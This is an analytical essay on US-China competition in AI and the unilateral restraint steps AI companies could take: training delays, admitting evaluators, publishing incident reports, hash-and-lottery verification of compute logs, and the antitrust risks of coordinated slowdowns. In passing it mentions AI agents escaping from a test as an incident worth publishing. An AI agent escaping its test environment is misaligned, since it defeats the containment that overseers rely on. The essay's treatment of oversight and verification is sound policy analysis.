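Trump has rejected slowing AI development. In September he was reluctant even to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His announcement in November changed his position on guardrails but not on speed. At the same press conference he urged communities to accept new data centres, and said of superintelligence, "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

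Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would use pressure to bring about cooperation. *Coercive Cooperation* describes two great powers that each choose between seeking a stable defence and seeking domination. If both choose defence, each gets 95 points. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, either could win or lose 100, and neither can estimate its chances. Drexler thinks rational, well-informed states that trusted each other would choose defence, but he also thinks most officials regard a stable defence as technically impossible and never consider it. He believes advanced AI could make it possible by designing defensive weapons and verification systems and producing them in very large numbers.

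On his numbers, domination is still worth five points more than defence against a rival that has chosen defence. A small risk of failure would remove that advantage. If an attempt at domination has a 10% chance of failing and setting off a contest worth zero on average, it is worth 90, less than the 95 from joint defence. The harder problem is that a state loses 100 if it chooses defence and its rival attempts domination. With the same assumptions, a state should choose defence only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will do the same. If it expects to lose 50 points on average in a contest, the threshold falls to about 83%, which still requires a great deal of trust.

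Drexler borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat of punishment and a warning of what will happen anyway. He thinks a government that wants cooperation should mostly warn its rival about the dangers of an uncontrolled race and publish detailed evidence that defence could work. It could also use ordinary diplomatic leverage, though he advises against open confrontation. He expects that some officials on the other side already agree and would find the pressure useful in internal arguments. The change would come in small steps and would redirect military industries towards defence rather than close them.

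Osgood wanted to reassure a frightened rival, whereas Drexler wants to make it more afraid of the race. The two approaches can work together, since a rival that fears the race may be readier to notice a concession. But Drexler also says that a state that understands mutual security and still rejects it shows signs of hostile intent, and that the other side would then naturally arm faster. If a government refused only because it doubted that the proposed systems were defensive, that reaction could restart the process Osgood described. Drexler's case also depends on defence being feasible, which he supports with the broad claim that well-placed AI resources "can thwart anything".

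### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Xi has coupled talk of AI control and misuse with demands about how the United States should treat China. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he described the relationship as one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and called for "concrete action" to carry out what the leaders had agreed. These remarks do not commit China to slowing its own companies. His calls for human control require little of a government that already supervises its technology companies closely, and they let him appear more cautious than Trump.

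Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, was less diplomatic. He said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while it kept its technological advantage. This is a fair summary of what Bessent and Amodei have each said they want, although they disagree about much else.

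The same state-owned newspaper also published an article on nuclear weapons, just after Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war could not be won and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The article argued that three-way negotiations would be "neither fair nor realistic" for now, because China's arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The same reasoning could easily apply to AI, and a Chinese official who accepts it would probably object to limits on AI for as long as China is behind.

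Some outside analysts think China gains from the talks themselves. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, as saying that Beijing's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China would welcome more rounds of the AI dialogue whatever it intended to do about AI, so its attendance would not be a sign of restraint.

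### A pause for the leader and for the follower

McGuire observed that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A pause therefore means something different to each country, and the difference depends on how they define the pause.

Suppose that the American lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range of six to twelve. If both countries stop training more capable models on the same day and restart a year later, the lead is still nine months, so the United States has given up only progress and China has agreed to stay behind. If they instead agree to stop at a certain level of capability, American companies reach it first and wait, and the lead is gone when Chinese companies reach it nine months later. A government that cares mainly about its rank would accept stopping on the same date if it was ahead and at the same level if it was behind.

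Amodei and OpenAI have both proposed limits based on capability, which should suit Beijing better than the White House. But if export controls slow Chinese companies enough, the Americans might wait at the limit for years before Chinese companies caught up. China would then see a limit it could not reach and a ban on the equipment it needed to get there. A long pause in training would also give China time to improve its own chips, so the American government has a reason to distrust even a pause that starts on the same date in both countries.

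Fear of a shared disaster could outweigh all of this, as it can in formal models of the race. But neither government has yet said or done anything to suggest that it fears losing control of AI more than it fears coming second.

### Chip controls during a summit

On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. The change took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions with its own. The two countries were therefore exchanging sanctions, or preparing to, rather than concessions.

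Controls can be compatible with conciliation. Osgood told the initiator to keep its deterrent, and an American official could argue that a lead in chips serves the same purpose, because it lets the United States risk a concession without being overtaken. This argument supports keeping existing controls better than it supports adding new ones during an overture. Osgood allowed firmness in answer to exploitation, but the November rule was meant to close loopholes and did not respond to anything China had done about an AI concession. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American policy on chips had little to do with China's conduct.

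Relaxing the controls might not work as a first step either. The United States already licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, and Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to develop its own. He has an interest in making the controls look harmless, but if he is right, China does not much want what Washington has been offering. The United States would then have to make a larger and riskier concession on chips for Beijing to value it.

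The trade dispute could also disrupt the AI talks, since the first dialogue took place within the trade consultations. The current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could end too, even if neither side has any complaint about AI.

### Whose restraint it is

Chinese officials who read about Anthropic's training delay would have had trouble treating it as an American concession. Trump had not asked for it, other American companies went on releasing models, and his government tightened chip export controls the same month. Anthropic supports those controls, and Amodei has written of the danger of leaving AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". To Beijing, the delay may look like one hostile company's decision about its own product. China could even gain from it without owing the American government anything in return.

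The American government could adopt a company's step as its own. For example, it could make Amodei's waiting period a legal requirement and tell Beijing that it would keep the rule for a year whatever China did. Congress would have to pass such a law, and the Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the election. But a law would be harder to reverse than a president's remark at a press conference, which would matter to Beijing because it expects to deal with a different president in 2029.

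## Which AI concessions a rival could see, match and trust

Beijing is unlikely to count Anthropic's training delay as an American concession, and even OpenAI can see little of it. Other steps would be easier for a rival to see and copy. Bidgood and Revill end their study of the initiatives of 1969, 1985 and 1991 with advice for governments, which depends on what a government wants from its step:

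- To rebuild trust, it should tell its rival privately before it tells the public, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss the step as propaganda.
- To get a matching step, it should act when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, and choose something costly and hard to reverse.
- To reach a new agreement, it should say exactly what the step covers and then publicly prove that it has carried it out, whether or not the rival responds or even believes it.

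They warn that three cases cannot establish general rules, and the cases support some of this advice better than the rest. Nixon gave Moscow no private notice, and a treaty followed anyway. Gorbachev stopped testing for 19 months without a matching halt, while Bush gave up weapons he hardly needed and got an answer in eight days. The size of the sacrifice alone explains little. The advice about similar stages fits the cases better, because the United States still had new weapons to test in 1985, whereas both countries had largely finished modernising by 1991.

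A step may not need to be hard to reverse if a rival would notice the reversal at once. In the study's annex, Rabia Akhtar notes that India and Pakistan have both refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a binding treaty, through repeated crises. Either could resume testing at any time, but not secretly, because other countries' instruments would probably record the explosion. Akhtar thinks such steps may never lead to an agreement, but can gain time and make a rival more predictable.

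### Where this conflicts with Osgood

Osgood worried that a rival would exploit the initiator, so he wanted a first step that carried little risk and left the initiator able to restore its earlier position. Bidgood and Revill worry more that the rival will not believe the initiator, so they want a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to undo. An initiator that follows only Osgood may choose a step so safe that a cheat would take it too, which was the problem in the earlier trust calculation. It may give up something it later needs if it follows only Bidgood and Revill.

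The conflict is smaller when the initiator's loss does not help the rival. Bush's destruction of thousands of warheads was hard to reverse, but it gave Moscow little to exploit. A company that admits evaluators loses some secrecy and risks embarrassing findings, but its rivals gain only what the evaluators publish or leak. A training delay is harder to reconcile with Osgood's advice, because a rival that keeps training gains the time the company loses.

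The advice about timing is also awkward for AI companies because they train and release models on different schedules. A halt on a fixed date favors a company that has just finished a model over one that is about to start. A rule tied to each company's own schedule, such as a wait after every new model, avoids much of this problem because each company bears the burden in turn.

### Seven steps compared

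The table applies both sets of advice to steps one company could take alone. The less a step's benefit depends on others joining, the less the mutual-adoption requirement applies to it.

| Step | Cost to the company | What a rival can observe | How easily the company can reverse it or a rival exploit it | Does the benefit depend on others joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing incident data | Embarrassment, lawsuits and official attention | The reports, but not what they omit | The company can stop reporting but cannot recall old reports. Rivals gain some publicity. | Very little. Others can fix the same weakness. |
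| Sharing safety research | Staff time and perhaps a product advantage | The whole paper, which rivals can test | The company cannot take it back. Rivals can use it free, possibly to improve capabilities. | Hardly at all |
| Admitting evaluators | Secrecy, staff time and unwelcome findings | The evaluators' presence, published terms and reports | The company can narrow or end access. Rivals gain mainly from leaks. | Little, unless the aim is to verify a joint limit |
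| Disclosing computing use | Clues to its strategy | The figures, and roughly how large its data centres are | The company can stop publishing. Rivals can plan around old figures. | Partly. One company's figures inform the public but cannot show the whole industry's pace. |
| Delaying a training run | Time, and perhaps customers later | Very little | The company can restart any day but cannot recover the lost weeks. Rivals can use them to get ahead. | Mostly. The company may train a safer model, but others can keep the race going. |
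| Waiting before using a model in research | The new model's advantage over the old one | Almost nothing without an evaluator inside | The company can end the wait or relabel the work. Rivals can continue without waiting. | Mostly, although the wait may reveal a fault before the model helps build its successor |
| Withholding a release | Sales and customers | The product's absence, but not its use inside the company | The company can release it any day. Rivals can take its customers. | Partly. The benefit fades once a rival sells an equally capable model. |

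Safety research and incident data come closest to being exempt from the requirement. If one company explains how its agents escaped from a test, every other company can look for the same weakness. Research is the weaker signal, since a company that cared only about winning might publish a paper for its reputation. Incident reports are more convincing because they can hurt the company that publishes them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, which alleged 80 incidents, gives companies good reason not to report incidents.

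Withholding a release is the easiest restraint step for rivals to see, but its effect may not last long when American companies are only a few months apart. It also doesn't slow research if the company keeps using the model internally. A training delay or a waiting period does slow the company's own research, but rivals can barely see these steps and can exploit them. So the steps that depend least on other companies are mostly transparency steps, which do little to slow anyone down. They could still prepare for restraint, because an evaluator already inside a company can confirm a later delay that rivals would otherwise have to take on trust.

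In the same annex, however, Christopher Park warns that greater openness about biology may not make anyone more confident, because prohibited work is hard to tell from legitimate work, and that hostile readers may distort what a government reveals. He therefore suggests narrower disclosures. A government could disclose its military training, since an army that never practises with a weapon is unlikely to use it well. It could also describe how it reviews its defensive research without revealing the research itself.

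AI companies could copy Park's second suggestion. Anthropic, for example, could publish who decides which experiments qualify for the safety exemption from its 14-day wait, and how many they turn down. This would reveal little about its methods and make the exemption harder to abuse.

### Proving compliance without a treaty

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes demonstrative verification, a way a government could prove that it is keeping a promise even if its rival refuses to take part. The government makes a precise promise, publishes in advance the procedure it will use to prove compliance, and relies on evidence that outsiders can obtain for themselves, such as commercial satellite images. Ordinary openness is easy to challenge because the government decides what to show, and a rival can decline an invitation to look. Russia ran into both problems when it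 displayed its 9M729 missile in 2019.

Their main example is a government with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It wants to prove this without revealing which silos are loaded:

1. The government publishes the locations of all 300 silos and draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones.
2. It turns each entry on the secret list into a hash, a code that anyone can recompute once they know the entry but that does not reveal the entry. It publishes the hashes, so it cannot change the list later without being caught.
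3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. The source could be a lottery such as EuroMillions, or a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
4. The government reveals both entries, and anyone can check them against the hashes. A further random choice picks one of the two silos.
5. The next day the government opens that silo while commercial satellites photograph it. Patton and Podvig judge that a day is too short to remove a missile after the draw.

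Suppose the government secretly loads 150 silos, leaving only 150 empty. Then 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If those entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a one in four chance of exposing the cheating, and four demonstrations over two years have about a 68% chance. The government could instead unload 50 silos before each demonstration and reload them afterwards. That would take 100 operations every six months, which Patton and Podvig think other countries would probably notice.

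A cleverer way to cheat would be to list 50 of the empty silos twice. The procedure draws two entries to guard against this, but Patton and Podvig acknowledge that it has only a small chance of finding a duplicate. With 50 duplicates, one draw of two entries has about a one in 400 chance of picking the same silo twice. An inspector who could read the whole list would spot the duplicates immediately, so demonstrative verification cannot fully replace inspection.

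A government's general openness also affects how far others can trust its concessions. The initiatives provided for no inspections, but outsiders can follow American military planning and purchasing, so Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991. They are much less sure about Russia, which is more secretive. They also stress that verification ends in a political judgement, since governments can treat the same facts as grounds for an accusation or as a problem to settle quietly.

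### Checking training runs and computing use

Patton and Podvig's three case studies concern missiles, stored warheads and satellites, all of which outsiders can observe from a distance. Aditya Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that AI development is different. He objects to Amodei's use of the American-Soviet missile limits as a model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, because outsiders cannot measure a rate of improvement the way satellites can count missiles. Sinha writes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes.

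Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, so a company could offer some proof of restraint by shutting one down. This would be very expensive because the company could otherwise use the chips to serve customers. A company that only delays a training run will normally use the chips for something else, and the building will look much the same.

An evaluator inside the company can see more, and could adapt the silo procedure. Each week the company would publish hashes of a log of all its computing jobs, and a public lottery would then choose parts of the log for the evaluator to inspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret pretraining run takes 30% of the company's computing. If the lottery picks ten hours of chip time at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one belongs to that run. A forbidden experiment that took 1% would go undetected about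 nine times in ten. The procedure would work much better for a promise to delay a large training run than for the 14-day wait, which a company could break with small experiments.

The evaluator would also have to check that the log was complete. A company could leave out a rented data centre or describe a training job as work for customers. Electricity bills and chip purchases would help reveal missing computers, but the evaluator would have to inspect the code to detect a relabelled job. Rivals would need to see only the hashes and the evaluator's verdict, so the company could keep its methods secret.

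A rival would still have to trust the evaluator. Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps some power to redact. He also reports a complaint by David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, which answers part of the objection. A government could answer more of it by choosing the evaluators itself.

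Even a trusted evaluator could not currently verify compliance with Amodei's speed limit. METR could only place Anthropic's rate of progress between 1.3 and 3 times the previous year's rate. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times that rate, METR could not have said whether the company had kept its promise. Companies would do better to make promises about dates, computing power or permitted uses, which an evaluator has some chance of checking.

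### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Private notice, which helped Bush in 1991, is legally risky for companies. If Amodei called Altman to say he was about to delay a model, and Altman then delayed one too, a court might treat the call as evidence of an illegal agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals to agree to restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for cooperative research, give only partial protection.

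Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. He would defend them under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can allow a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs.

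A shared safety standard can also break competition law if it discourages companies from doing better. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a 14-day wait would therefore need to leave each other free to wait longer.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September. They claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown largely in public, through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis that day. They say the slowdown reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

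These are only allegations, and publicly supporting an idea is different from agreeing to carry it out. But the plaintiffs' position shows why acting alone is legally safer. They don't object if a company decides on its own to slow its progress for safety. Such a company has made no agreement with its rivals, and neither has a rival that later makes the same decision for its own reasons.

### Whether an invitation is safe

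GRIT also requires inviting the rival to respond, and an invitation can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, an American publisher of coupon inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to invite its main competitor to end a price war. Valassis settled. That case concerned prices, and it is uncertain whether the commission would treat an appeal for safer AI the same way.

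The wording of a pledge would probably matter. A conditional pledge such as "we will slow down if you do" looks most like an offer, because a rival could accept it simply by slowing down. An unconditional first step is safer, since the company acts whatever its rivals do. But readers may find an invitation even in careful wording. Amodei wrote only that he hoped Anthropic's steps would be useful to others, yet *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) was introduced with the claim that Anthropic wanted other AI companies to do the same, which a plaintiff's lawyer could also claim.

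In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani's report in the Los Angeles Times (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting to provide safety assurance. Both could be right, about different steps. A company can admit evaluators or publish incident reports without reducing its output, and can invite others to do the same at fairly low risk. An agreement on how long to delay training is much more likely to need a waiver.

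Disclosing computing use falls somewhere between. Companies that told one another their future training dates and computing plans could use the information to coordinate how much each produced. If an evaluator published figures for past use instead, that risk would be lower, but a rival would also learn less about what to expect.

A company can also ask the government to make everyone slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation. This is probably the legally safest way for a company to try to get its rivals to slow down.
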